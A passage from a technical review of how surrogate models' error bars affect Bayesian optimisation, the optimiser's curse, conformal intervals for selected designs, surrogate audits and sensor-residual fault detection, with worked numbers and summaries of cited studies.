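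An error in σ(x) can change a single choice and still cost the search very little. In the adhesive example, understating the σ of the unfamiliar recipe B (μ = 9.5, σ = 2) by about 10% made the laboratory test the safe recipe A first. Suppose A comes out at 10.5 as predicted, and the untested recipes near it have μ = 10.5 and σ = 0.2, which gives them an expected improvement of 0.08. B's score now depends on how badly the surrogate understates its σ:

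| σ for B | B's expected improvement | What the laboratory tests next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.40 | B |
| 1.33 | 0.17 | B |
| 1 | 0.08 | B or a recipe near A |
| 0.67 | 0.02 | A recipe near A |
| 0.2 | 0.00000001 | A recipe near A |

If σ is at least half its correct size, the mistake wastes about one evaluation. At a third of the correct size, the search doesn't test B until tests near A have shrunk the error bars there to about 0.05. At a tenth, it effectively never tests B. This fits the results of Foldager and colleagues, who found that moderate errors had little effect and extreme ones caused a steep loss. It also fits the Forrester run, where narrow intervals kept the search out of the gap.

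The error bars also need a sensible order across candidates. Multiplying every σ(x) by the same constant doesn't change that order, so Foldager and colleagues' experiment tested only the size. Li and colleagues' hybrids come closer to testing the order, and the results favour the Gaussian process's error bars, which grow with distance from the designs already tested. But swapping in another model's error bars changes their size as well as their order. A direct test would shuffle the same σ values between candidates, and none of these studies did that.

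A search that explores by other means needs neither. SNBO explores through random changes and spacing, and the version of Thompson sampling that Oliveira analysed explores by training a new network from random weights before each evaluation. An engineer with a poor σ(x) could also spread the first ten or more designs evenly, or set aside a few evaluations for random designs.

The third premise, that the right action depends on the size of the error, is therefore only partly true of a search. The evidence supports fixing error bars that are wrong by a large factor, but gives little reason to use scarce evaluations to make them exact. Foldager and colleagues make one exception, for engineers who want to learn how the function behaves as well as find its best point. These engineers will use the surrogate's error bars after the search has ended, when no further evaluation will correct a mistake.

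## Errors at the design the optimiser picks

At the end of a search, the engineer takes the design with the best prediction, often one of thousands that nobody has simulated. The fifth premise of the argument is that the surrogate's error bar holds for that design. But choosing the best prediction favours designs whose errors happen to make them look better than they are, and designs unlike those in the training data. Either effect can make the error bar wrong for the chosen design even if it is right for the average design.

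### The optimiser's curse

Suppose 100 car shapes all have a true drag coefficient of 0.280, and a surrogate predicts each one with an independent, normally distributed error of σ = 10 counts (0.010). Its average absolute error is then 8 counts, about the same as that of Qiu and colleagues' network. If the engineer picks the shape with the lowest predicted drag, that prediction is on average 0.255, which is 25 counts too low. With 1,000 shapes it is 0.248. The surrogate is unbiased for every shape, but picking the lowest prediction selects the shape whose drag it underestimates most.

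Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints their results for up to ten options. The table extends these results to more options and adds the coverage of the winner's interval, assuming perfectly calibrated error bars.

| Equally good candidates | How much too good the winner's prediction is, on average | Chance that the winner's 95% interval contains the truth |
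|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 93% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 78% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | Almost 0% |

The network has a 2.5% chance of overestimating each candidate's performance by more than 1.96σ. With 100 candidates, at least one such error is very likely, and the optimiser picks the candidate with the largest overestimate.

The curse doesn't require normal errors or equally good designs. Let f be a quantity to maximise, x̂ the design with the highest prediction, and x* the design that is truly best. Then

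μ(x̂) − f(x̂) ≥ μ(x̂) − f(x*) ≥ μ(x*) − f(x*).

The left inequality holds because x* is at least as good as x̂, and the right one holds because x̂ has the highest prediction. If the surrogate is unbiased for every design, the last expression averages zero, so the average over-prediction at x̂ is at least zero.

The optimiser's curse is weaker when the designs' true values differ more. For three designs with true values one σ apart, the chosen design is over-predicted by 0.54σ on average and is the best of the three 73% of the time (Smith and Winkler, 2007, *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*). Their original paper gave the over-prediction as 0.22σ because of a mistake in the simulation.

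Shared errors also reduce the extra error from picking the best design, because an error common to every car does not affect which one the optimiser picks. If the errors of any two designs have a correlation of 0.75, the extra error from picking the best of 100 falls from 2.5σ to about 1.25σ. A surrogate's errors on similar shapes are usually correlated, so 1,000 variants of one car behave like a much smaller number of independent candidates.

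When the shapes are equally good, the curse doesn't make the choice any worse, but it does harm when the engineer relies on the predicted value. Suppose the drag limit is 0.270, so none of the 100 shapes meets it. The winner's prediction of 0.255 with σ = 10 counts gives a 7% chance of missing the limit, although the car is certain to miss it.

### Shrinking the winner's prediction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and pull it towards the average. Suppose the true drags of the candidates vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and each prediction is the true drag plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a candidate's true drag is

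m + b(μ − m), with b = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

*SAGE* (2026), a method that improves AI prompts by testing variants against each other, applies this formula to the variants that win. Without the adjustment, their measured gains add up to 29.4%, which the paper calls optimistically biased. The noise in the comparisons was larger than the real differences between variants, so b was below one half.

For the cars, suppose m is 0.280 and τ and σ are both 10 counts. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 counts, and the lowest of 100 is on average 35 counts below the mean, at 0.245. Since b is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.262, with a remaining standard deviation of 7 counts. The true drag of the selected cars, averaged over many such selections, is also 0.262.

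An understated σ makes this correction too small. The engineer doesn't know τ but can estimate τ² by subtracting σ² from the variance of the predictions. With the right σ, this gives 200 − 100 = 100. If the surrogate's σ is 3.3 counts, it gives 200 − 11 = 189, and b rises to 0.94. The corrected estimate is then 0.247 with a standard deviation of 3.2 counts, almost five standard deviations from the true average, which is still 0.262.

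A σ(x) that differs between designs can also change which design is the best choice. Suppose shape A has a predicted drag 30 counts below the mean with σ = 5, and shape B is 36 counts below it with σ = 15. With τ = 10, shrinking leaves A 24 counts below the mean and B only 11, so A is the better choice. If the surrogate wrongly gives B a σ of 5 as well, B stays 29 counts below the mean and is chosen instead. A large σ is a reason to test a design during a search, since the test will measure its actual drag, but a reason to discount the prediction when the engineer has to choose without another test.

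The correction isn't always needed. A Gaussian process already pulls its predictions towards the prior mean for designs unlike its data. If its kernel and noise settings are right, μ(x) is the average of f(x) given the data for every design, including the one with the best prediction. There is then no optimiser's curse, and shrinking the predictions again would make them too cautious.

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because someone has to supply the probability distributions. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a study of online experiments at Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian results are sensitive to the assumed distribution, arguably more so after selection. An engineer with a surrogate can estimate σ from held-back designs, but only if the surrogate's errors on those designs resemble its errors on the designs the optimiser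 picks.

### Designs chosen by the model that predicts them

Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, point out that a random held-out set doesn't represent the designs a search will evaluate, because the search looks for designs better than those in its data. An optimiser looking for low drag may move to long tails and low roofs that are rare among the simulated cars the surrogate was trained on. The surrogate's errors there can be much larger than on the held-out set, as they were for aerofoils at unfamiliar angles.

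Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The training designs are independent draws from one distribution. The model fitted to them determines a new distribution, from which the engineer draws the next design. The physics stays the same, so a given shape has the same drag as before, but the choice of shapes now depends on the training data, including their noise and gaps.

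Split conformal prediction loses its guarantee here. It assumes that the new car is drawn at random from the same source as the held-back cars, but an optimiser tends to pick a design with one of the largest underestimates of drag. In the example with 100 equally good shapes, a 90% conformal interval would be about ±16 counts, and it would contain the chosen shape's true drag less than 1% of the time. Holding back more cars would make the 16-count estimate more precise but would not fix the low coverage.

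Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tested ordinary conformal bounds on synthetic data, using designs proposed by optimising a surrogate trained on a fixed dataset. The bounds had a target of 90% but held for 41.6% of the proposed designs.

### Weighted conformal intervals

If the engineer knows how the new designs differ from the old ones, it's possible to correct for the difference. Fannjiang and colleagues give each held-back design a weight,

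v(x) = p_design(x)/p_train(x),

the probability of x under the design procedure divided by its probability under the training distribution. Held-back designs that resemble the proposed ones then count for more.

Suppose 10% of the training cars are estates and the rest are fastbacks, but 60% of the cars the optimiser proposes are estates. Each estate then gets a weight of 60/10 = 6 and each fastback 40/90 = 0.44. Among 99 held-back cars, the 90 fastbacks have a total weight of 40 and the nine estates 54. A newly proposed estate adds 6, for a total of 100. The cars whose errors fall outside a 90% interval can have a combined weight of at most 10. The new car's error is unknown, so the method counts it as larger than any other, which uses 6 of the 10. Excluding even one held-back estate would raise the excluded weight to 12, so the interval must cover the errors of all nine.

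If only five of the 99 had been estates, with the training share at 5%, the new car's weight would be about 10.8% of the total. No finite interval would then guarantee coverage, so the method would return an infinitely wide one. If the optimiser can propose a kind of car that the training distribution could never produce, the weight is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply.

This calculation treats the surrogate as fixed, which is correct when the held-back cars were not used to train it. An engineer with little data may want to use every result for both training and calibration. The weights then depend on the surrogate that each possible result would have produced. The direct way to compute them is to refit the model for every combination of data point and possible value of the new result. For linear models and Gaussian processes, Fannjiang and colleagues reduce the work to one fit per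 data point, plus one more.

They tested the method on proteins because earlier experiments had measured every variant in the set. The first test used 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein and a linear model fitted to between 96 and 384 of them. New proteins were drawn at random with probability proportional to e^(λμ(x)), where μ(x) is the model's prediction, so a larger λ favours high predictions more strongly. Over 2,000 trials per setting, the coverage of the 90% intervals stayed close to 90% and never went above 92.4%. At the highest λ with 96 or 192 training proteins, many intervals covered the whole range of possible brightness, so they were valid but gave no information about how bright a protein would be.

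The second test used a neural network trained on more than seven million variants of a virus shell protein, with 10,000 others for calibration. Coverage was again very close to 90%. Almost no design got an infinitely wide interval up to λ = 4, but more than 17% did at λ = 7. This is good evidence that an engineer can get reliable intervals for designs chosen using a network, and that infinitely wide intervals are a clear sign that the search has moved too far.

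The conditions were unusually favourable. Protein engineers often know the training distribution because they made the variants by random substitution. Engineers also know it if they spread simulated cars evenly over the allowed ranges, as Qiu and colleagues did. But the design procedure must also assign a known probability to each design, and an optimiser that returns only the single best shape doesn't do this. The engineer would have to draw designs at random, giving those with better predictions a higher chance of being chosen.

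Choi's method does not require knowing the training distribution. If the proposals follow the training distribution tilted by a factor e^(λμ(x)), the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on μ(x), so the weights can be computed from the surrogate's predictions. The method calculates a lower bound on each design's true value and passes only designs whose bound exceeds the target. In the same synthetic test, it raised coverage from 41.6% to 99.0%, which is more cautious than the 90% coverage target, and passed 16.7% of the proposed designs.

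These guarantees hold on average over designs drawn from the stated procedure. An engineer who draws 100 designs and builds the one with the best prediction makes a second selection that the weights don't account for. Using the intervals to choose λ, as Fannjiang and colleagues recommend, causes the same problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this choice makes the design procedure depend further on the calibration data, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

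### Conformal methods inside a search

In Bayesian optimisation, the data come from a sequence of such selections. Stanton and colleagues restrict the search to places where conformal intervals should still hold. The user sets a tolerance α for how often the intervals may miss the true value, and the acquisition function favours the region where coverage is at least 1 − α. At α = 1, the search is ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In their example, the eight known points lie in one corner of a two-variable test function. The ordinary confidence-bound search moves far from these points, while the restricted search with α = 0.35 stays near them.

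The program has to estimate the density ratio, because the search has no explicit distribution over designs. Stanton and colleagues state that the coverage theorem doesn't apply to data collected by a search, which aren't independent draws. In their experiments, coverage at the evaluated designs still improved significantly. The search found good designs faster when the Gaussian process was a poor match for the function, and about as fast otherwise.

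Online conformal prediction avoids the density ratio by learning from each result. In its simplest form, with a target of 90%, the program updates the half-width q of its intervals after every evaluation:

q_next = q + η(miss − 0.1),

where miss is 1 if the result fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and η is a step size. Each miss widens the interval a lot and each hit narrows it a little. Adding up T updates gives

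miss rate = 0.1 + (q_last − q_first)/(ηT).

As the number of evaluations grows, the right-hand side approaches 0.1 whatever designs the search picks, provided q stays bounded. Suppose η is 5 counts and q has to grow from 15 to 40 counts as the search reaches unfamiliar shapes. The intervals then miss the true value 20% of the time over 50 evaluations and 11% of the time over 500.

*Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction* (Kim, Zecchin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that varies the correction across the input space, so that misses in one region mainly widen the intervals there. Its guarantees also cover noisy results under mild assumptions, whereas those of an earlier online method covered only noise-free ones. The method outperformed the earlier conformal searches on synthetic and real problems that the Gaussian process modelled poorly. Its guarantee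 of even coverage across regions still assumes independent draws.

All online guarantees concern long-run coverage, so a search can have 90% coverage over 50 evaluations even if the design the engineer builds is one of the five misses. The method also needs the true result for each design it learns from, so it offers little protection for a final design that nobody will test.

Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, applied an online method to a small neural network that predicts how well other networks will perform on a device. Their program skips a candidate if the upper end of its prediction interval falls below a threshold. Coverage stayed within about 0.001 of the target, and the program skipped 25–50% of the evaluations without visible loss. But the intervals were calibrated to a quick test. When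 the program scored candidates after 12 rounds of training but kept a threshold meant for 200, it discarded many good ones. An engineer who calibrates a surrogate against a coarse simulation could reject good designs in the same way.

Prinster and colleagues start from a design procedure that the engineer knows to be safe and limit how much more often the new procedure may propose any given design. With a limit of 4, a design that the old procedure proposed 1% of the time can come up at most about 4% of the time. The program chooses the largest limit for which the estimated rate of bad outcomes, such as proteins that can't be made, stays within the user's tolerance at that limit and at every smaller one.

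The guarantee holds for a finite number of results and extends to several rounds of search, but it requires that small changes in the data don't change the chosen limit much. In protein experiments, moderate limits even improved the search, because it wasted fewer evaluations on impossible designs. An engineer can't use the method without a safe design procedure to start from.

### Accurate surrogates that choose badly

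Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, ask when an engineer can rely on a surrogate's judgement of designs instead of testing them. They first rule out accuracy as the criterion. Accuracy is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the true results that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect.

Suppose 500 adhesive recipes have strength 10 and another 500 have strength 0. The surrogate predicts all of them exactly except one with strength 0, for which it predicts 11. The squared errors sum to 121 and the squared deviations from the mean strength of 5 sum to 25,000, so R² is 1 − 121/25,000 = 0.995. Yet an optimiser that picks the highest prediction chooses the recipe with strength 0. A surrogate with a very low R² can still pick the best recipe. If two recipes have strengths 0 and 10 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 30, its R² is −7 and it picks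 the right one.

Similarly, testing a surrogate on random designs can show how often it makes large errors, but not how likely those errors are to affect the design the optimiser picks. Suppose the surrogate badly over-predicts 1% of all candidates. If these errors are large enough to put the affected candidates at the top of the ranking, the winner among 100 random candidates will be one of them 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% of the time. If the errors affect only poor candidates that never reach the top, the winner will never be one of them.

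Ma and Zhao fitted the same kind of linear model twice to one task. The two fits over-predicted 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than a set tolerance. When each fit was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, the first never over-predicted its choice by more than the tolerance, but the second always did.

They also looked for warning signs that need no new evaluations. For linear models, distance from the training data identified the bad fits almost perfectly, because their top-ranked candidates were far from the data. For a method based on decision trees, distance was no help, though this result rests on only seven bad fits out of 60. An error bar that grows with distance from the data, like that of a Gaussian process, would therefore probably catch the linear models' failures but might miss those of the tree-based method.

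### Auditing the designs the surrogate selects

Ma and Zhao's remedy is to test the surrogate in the way the engineer will use it:

1. Draw 100 candidates from the program that will generate the real ones.
2. Let the surrogate pick its favourite.
3. Run the true evaluation on that favourite only.
4. Repeat this until there are 120 evaluated favourites.
5. Sort their true results and take the 12th worst as the floor.

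With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future favourites will have a true value below the floor. This holds for any surrogate, because future favourites are drawn at random from the same source as the 120 audited ones. A poor surrogate gets a low floor, so the engineer knows not to expect much from it.

They compared the audit with an ordinary conformal floor, which subtracts a fixed margin from each prediction, on 16 combinations of task, surrogate and training data. The margin came from 120 random candidates, so both methods used the same number of true evaluations, and both allowed 20% of designs to fall below the floor.

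| | Random candidates below the floor | Selected candidates below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal floor | 12–23% | 0–99% |
| Audit floor | – | 4–15% |

The 99% was the worst case, a linear model trained only on poor designs. On average, the conformal floor failed for 35% of the selected designs in one task and 48% in the other. Its failure rate stayed within the limit in six of the 16 combinations, but in those the floor was much lower than the audit's and so less useful.

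One advantage of the conformal floor is that it gives a separate value for each design. The audit gives a single floor for all the designs that the surrogate might select, so the engineer can't use it to tell which of two favoured designs is riskier.

### How well the audit predicts performance

Ma and Zhao used three tasks for which the true value of every candidate is known. Two involved choosing settings for standard machine-learning models, from 1,152 and 576 options, and the third involved choosing among 15,625 designs for a small image-recognition network. They fitted 216 surrogates on a fair sample of candidates and another 216 only on candidates from the worse half, then measured each surrogate's regret when it was used to pick the best of 100 candidates.

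They then compared this regret with R² and with a second audit measure, the chance that one new random candidate beats the design the surrogate predicts is best by more than a tolerance. Each round of this audit takes two true evaluations. The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with regret.

| Task and training data | R² | Audit, 120 rounds | Audit, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, fair sample | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
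| First model, worse half | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Second model, fair sample | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Second model, worse half | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Image network, fair sample | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Image network, worse half | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The last column is less impressive than it looks because, with enough rounds, the audit simulates the selection whose regret it is supposed to predict, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The 120-round column is the fairer test. R² was a reasonably good guide on the first model but a poor one on the image networks, and an engineer can't tell from R² alone which case applies.

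### What the audit costs and saves

The surrogate reduces the number of true evaluations needed when the engineer wants many good designs. In the image-network task, a good design was one in the top 1%, so finding one by testing random candidates takes about 100 true evaluations. When the surrogate screened 100 candidates at a time, 25.3% of those it ranked first were in the top 1%. Finding a good design then took about four true evaluations, a 25-fold reduction.

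That figure leaves out the 200 evaluations used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. For T good designs, the full number of evaluations per design is

1/0.253 + 320/T.

For 100 designs this is 7.2, a 14-fold reduction compared with random testing. The reduction is sixfold for 25 designs, and there is none at about four. Ma and Zhao note that a search that learns from its results, such as Bayesian optimisation, could close part of the gap.

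An audit of 120 car-drag simulations would take about 11,000 core-hours with Qiu and colleagues' method, which uses 90 core-hours per car. That is 1% of the computing time they used for their dataset. The same audit would take more than seven million core-hours with Ashton and colleagues' method. The crash dataset in NVIDIA's comparison had 150 simulations, so running 120 more for an audit would nearly double it.

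Guaranteeing that the surrogate's top-ranked design is close to the best of its 100 candidates takes far more true evaluations than guaranteeing a minimum value for that design. For a failure rate of at most 10%, the audit requires at least 5,990 true evaluations, and Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can do fundamentally better. Engineers will usually have to settle for the guaranteed minimum value.

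How the engineer collects training data also affects this stronger guarantee. On a synthetic problem with eight inputs, a surrogate trained on random candidates needed 600 of them to meet the guarantee. A surrogate trained on the candidates with the highest predictions needed 1,800, partly because it never learned that other regions were worse. Data from a search that mostly exploits may therefore be a poor basis for a surrogate used to select designs on its own.

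When a surrogate fails the audit, the quickest way to repair it is to evaluate its highest-ranked candidates. In tests with deliberately damaged predictions, correcting the top-ranked ones restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 evaluations, while correcting randomly chosen ones had not restored it after 6,400.

### Limits of the study

Ma and Zhao's tasks are small, and none involves a physical design. A car with 20 continuous shape parameters has far more possible designs than the 15,625 in their largest task, so an optimiser can move much further from the training data. Their surrogates were linear models, decision-tree methods and a nearest-neighbour method, not neural networks, and were trained on 40 to 400 examples. The audit's guarantee doesn't depend on the type of surrogate, so it would hold for a neural network too, but the 99% failure rate and the 25-fold saving might be quite different.

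An audit also applies to only one trained model and one source of candidates. In tests, the old floors began to break the 20% limit once about a fifth of the candidate mix had shifted towards weak designs. Repeating the audit with the new mix fixed this in all 48 cases. Retraining the surrogate also invalidates the audit. Bayesian optimisation retrains after every evaluation, so an engineer would have to repeat the audit at every step, which would take more evaluations than the search itself.

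The audit is therefore best suited to a fixed surrogate that will be used to choose many designs. In one of Ma and Zhao's experiments, a surrogate trained on poor candidates predicted a score of 0.43 for the selected design, whose true score was 0.34, a gap of 22% of the whole range. One true evaluation of that design would have revealed the error, so an engineer who needs only one car shape should simulate the selected shape before relying on its predicted drag.

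## Error bars in fault detection and remaining-life prediction

An engineer can check the prediction for one car shape with a single true evaluation, but a monitoring system may predict a machine's sensor readings every second, too often for anyone to check each prediction. The gap between predicted and actual readings that triggers an alarm should depend on how wrong the prediction may be.

### Alarms from the gap between prediction and reading

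Machines fail rarely, so engineers usually train the network only on data from a healthy machine. For a jet engine, the network takes the flight conditions and power setting and predicts a reading such as the exhaust temperature. The residual is the gap between the measured value y and the prediction,

r = y − μ(x),

and the system raises an alarm when |r| exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the residuals of a healthy engine have a standard deviation σ of 2 degrees in cruise and 8 degrees in climb, and the aircraft spends equal time in each. An engineer who knows only the overall root mean square error, √((2² + 8²)/2) = 5.8 degrees, might set the threshold at three times that, 17.5 degrees. The table compares this with a threshold of 3σ(x), which is 6 degrees in cruise and 24 in climb. The figures are shares of single readings and assume normally distributed errors.

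| | Fixed threshold, 17.5 degrees | Threshold of 3σ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in cruise | Almost none | 0.3% |
| False alarms in climb | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 10-degree fault caught in cruise | 0.01% | 98% |
| 10-degree fault caught in climb | 17% | 4% |

The fixed threshold is so wide in cruise that the fault almost never crosses it, and so narrow in climb that ordinary scatter often crosses it. The 3σ(x) threshold detects fewer faults in climb, where 10 degrees is little more than the normal scatter, but the same fault is present in cruise, where the system will detect it.

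This works only if σ(x) is about right. If the network returns a σ of 1 degree in cruise instead of 2, the threshold drops to 3 degrees and 13% of healthy readings raise an alarm. If it returns 4 degrees, the threshold rises to 12 and the system catches the 10-degree fault in only 16% of readings. The network also needs an input that distinguishes climb from cruise, or it can't return different values of σ for them.

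Engineers can choose the multiple of σ from the false-alarm rate they will accept. For a rate P, the threshold is σ(x) Φ⁻¹(1 − P/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A rate of 1% gives 2.58σ. *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2026) derives the distribution of the residuals and then also sets the threshold from the allowed false-alarm rate.

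### Why one reading is not enough

At one reading a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% produces about ten false alarms an hour, so monitoring systems require a deviation to persist. If three readings in a row have to exceed 3σ and their errors are independent, a false alarm occurs about once in 14,000 hours, and any three readings in cruise still have a 93% chance of revealing the 10-degree fault.

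But successive errors are rarely independent. A network that predicts the temperature badly during a sharp change of power may do so for many seconds, so three large errors in a row can have the same cause. *TARD* (2025), a method for detecting faults as operating conditions change, smooths its anomaly score over a window of readings so that one extreme value can't raise an alarm. A longer window removes more false alarms but delays detection of real faults.

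### A jet-engine test on real flights

Weiss, Staudacher and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Full-Flight Data Based Engine Fault Detection with Neural Networks*, tested such a system on recorded flights of a regional jet. They took 300 consecutive flights of one engine and used the first 100 to train and validate the network. The network is trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss and predicts core speed, exhaust temperature and fuel flow once a second, with a σ for each.

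The predicted σ for exhaust temperature averaged about 3 degrees in climb and cruise and 6.5 degrees in descent, where the engine's power changes quickly. In cruise on the later flights, σ stayed at about 3 degrees while the reported error rose from 3.2 to 5.1 degrees. If that error is a root mean square, as its unit suggests, σ was probably too small on those flights, perhaps because the engine had aged.

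Their detector works in four steps:

1. Exclude the moments when the engine's control settings were rare in the training data.
2. Combine the three residuals into one distance, d = √(Σ rⱼ²/σⱼ²), and smooth it over time.
3. Count a reading as an outlier if d exceeds a limit.
4. Report a fault if the number of outliers in the flight exceeds another limit.

Because d combines the sensors, three readings that are each off by 2σ give d = 3.5, although none would cross a 3σ threshold alone.

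The exclusion step deals with model uncertainty. The training flights took place in summer, when crews seldom switch on anti-icing, which draws hot air from the engine. On one healthy flight, the measured exhaust temperature stayed close to the upper limit of μ + 2σ with the engine's anti-icing on, and exceeded it when the tail's anti-icing was also on. The network's σ had not increased enough to account for the lack of training data. Weiss and colleagues therefore multiply how often each of five settings occurred in the training data for that phase of flight, and exclude moments when the product is small.

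To measure detection, they simulated 12 faults with an engine model, most of them changes of about 1% in the efficiency or flow capacity of a component, and added the effects to the real measurements. They trained 100 networks to average out the effect of random starting weights. With false alarms on at most 0.5% of healthy flights, the detector found 2.8 times as many faults as a version that used σ alone, and needed about a seventh as many outliers to do so.

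Detection rates in that setting averaged 67% over the 12 faults, which implies about 24% without the exclusion step. They ranged from 92% for a loss of efficiency in the high-pressure turbine to 3% for an increase in that turbine's flow capacity, which the three available sensors hardly register. On average, the detector needed 7.9 minutes of faulty running in a 75-minute flight to flag a fault. For faults that began in the last quarter of the flight, the average detection rate was below 35%, partly because the error bars are widest in descent.

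These rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because Weiss and colleagues searched for the limits that gave the best detection rates and describe no separate set of flights for checking them. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% is also one flight in 200, so the strictest setting depends on a single false alarm.

### When the fault is itself unfamiliar

If a network is trained only on data from healthy machines, a fault can look like an unfamiliar operating condition. Designers want a surrogate's error bars to widen for unfamiliar inputs, but in fault detection the wider error bars can hide the fault.

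The 10-degree fault in cruise might also change the fuel flow, which is one of the network's inputs. If the training data did not include this combination of inputs, the network's estimate of model uncertainty might rise from 0 to 4 degrees. The total σ would then be √(2² + 4²) = 4.5 degrees, and the threshold would be 13.4 degrees. If the prediction were still correct, the system would catch the fault in 4% of readings instead of 98%.

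Leaving out model uncertainty altogether brings back the false alarms that Weiss and colleagues saw with anti-icing. The usual compromise is to widen the alarm threshold where the data are noisy, because healthy readings there often fall far from the prediction. When model uncertainty is high, the system instead reports an inconclusive result, because the prediction may be wrong and a gap between it and the reading is then not evidence for or against a fault.

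*Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a rule with three outcomes. It uses the spread between an ensemble's predictions as the model uncertainty.

- If the spread is above a limit, the system reports "out of range".
- If the spread is below the limit and |r| is more than 2.58σ(x), the system reports a fault.
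- If the spread is below the limit and |r| is smaller than that, the system draws no conclusion.

The σ(x) in the threshold still includes the spread, but the limit keeps its contribution small. The limit is the largest spread in the healthy training data, excluding the top 1%.

They tested the rule on a simulated system of two water tanks, the exhaust treatment of a heavy truck, and the air path of a petrol engine. Each system has several residuals covering different parts, so the pattern of alarms indicates where the fault is. The table shows the share of healthy readings that raised an alarm, the average rate at which residuals raised an alarm for a fault that should not affect them, and the share of readings during a fault that raised no alarm.

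| System | Rule | Alarms on healthy data | Alarms from unaffected residuals | Faulty readings with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | Fixed threshold | 4.3% | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| | Threshold from σ(x) | 1.2% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| | The same, with "out of range" | 1.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| Truck exhaust | Fixed threshold | 15.0% | 13.8% | 36.5% |
| | Threshold from σ(x) | 3.8% | 4.7% | 47.9% |
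| | The same, with "out of range" | 3.7% | 4.0% | 50.9% |
| Petrol engine | Fixed threshold | 2.5% | 4.8% | 34.6% |
| | Threshold from σ(x) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 35.9% |
| | The same, with "out of range" | 0.5% | 0.4% | 38.4% |

The threshold based on σ(x) removed most of the false alarms on healthy data. The "out of range" report hardly changed the number of these alarms, but in the two tanks it stopped many alarms that pointed to the wrong part. However, each residual in the two tanks then missed the faults it should detect in 44% of cases, up from 23%. The system as a whole missed only slightly more faults, because other residuals caught the same ones.

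A higher fixed threshold would also have produced fewer false alarms and more missed faults, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the error bars. Mohammadi and colleagues tuned the rules without fault data, as an engineer with a new machine would have to, and so did not compare the rules at equal false-alarm rates. They warn that rejecting unfamiliar readings can make detection worse if those readings carry signs of a fault.

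The choice of inputs used to measure unfamiliarity matters as much as the rule. Weiss and colleagues used only control settings. Wear doesn't switch on a turbine's anti-icing, for example, so unusual settings indicate an unusual flight rather than a fault. However, their simulated faults left the settings unchanged, so the test could not reveal any masking of faults. The ensemble in Mohammadi and colleagues' study responds to any input that mattered in training, including sensors that a fault disturbs, but it can miss changes in inputs that had little influence. A separate detector that checked only whether the inputs resembled the training data gave a lower overall diagnosis error on two of the three systems.

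Completely separating faults from operating conditions may be impossible. *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (2026) argues that the two are coupled, so a network that ignores everything related to the operating condition also loses some evidence of faults. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) likewise describes changes in load or environment that cause errors indistinguishable from those of a real fault. An "out of range" report that lasts for hours under ordinary settings is therefore a reason to inspect the machine.

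### Fault types that the network has never met

Some networks also name the type of fault, choosing from a fixed list. An ordinary one will assign a new kind of fault to one of the types it knows. Zhou, Droguett and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty-Informed Framework for Trustworthy Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Applications*, tested whether a Bayesian network could flag new faults for an expert. They used vibration recordings of healthy bearings and of bearings with damage to the inner ring, the outer ring, a ball, or all three, and left the recordings with only ball damage out of training.

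In one example, an ordinary neural network classified a bearing with ball damage as healthy, with high confidence. The Bayesian neural network gave widely varying answers across 100 random draws of its weights, so the system would have sent the case to an expert. Over the whole dataset, the Bayesian network separated ball damage from the known conditions with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90, depending on the uncertainty measure. It separated random noise from the known conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Testing only on random noise would have overstated how well the network flags realistic new faults, because these resemble the known ones.

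The test may also have been easier than diagnosing faults in a factory. Zhou and colleagues cut each ten-second recording into about 2,000 pieces, and the sizes of their datasets imply that pieces of the same recording went into both training and testing. Recordings of a known fault on a different machine would probably resemble the training data less than these test pieces did, and the model's uncertainty about them would overlap more with its uncertainty about a new fault.

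The uncertainty limit for calling an expert is set using only known fault types. Held-back cases of these types are sorted from least to most uncertain, and accepted up to the point where, say, 3% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. This controls the error rate on familiar faults, but not how many unfamiliar faults are diagnosed without an expert being called.

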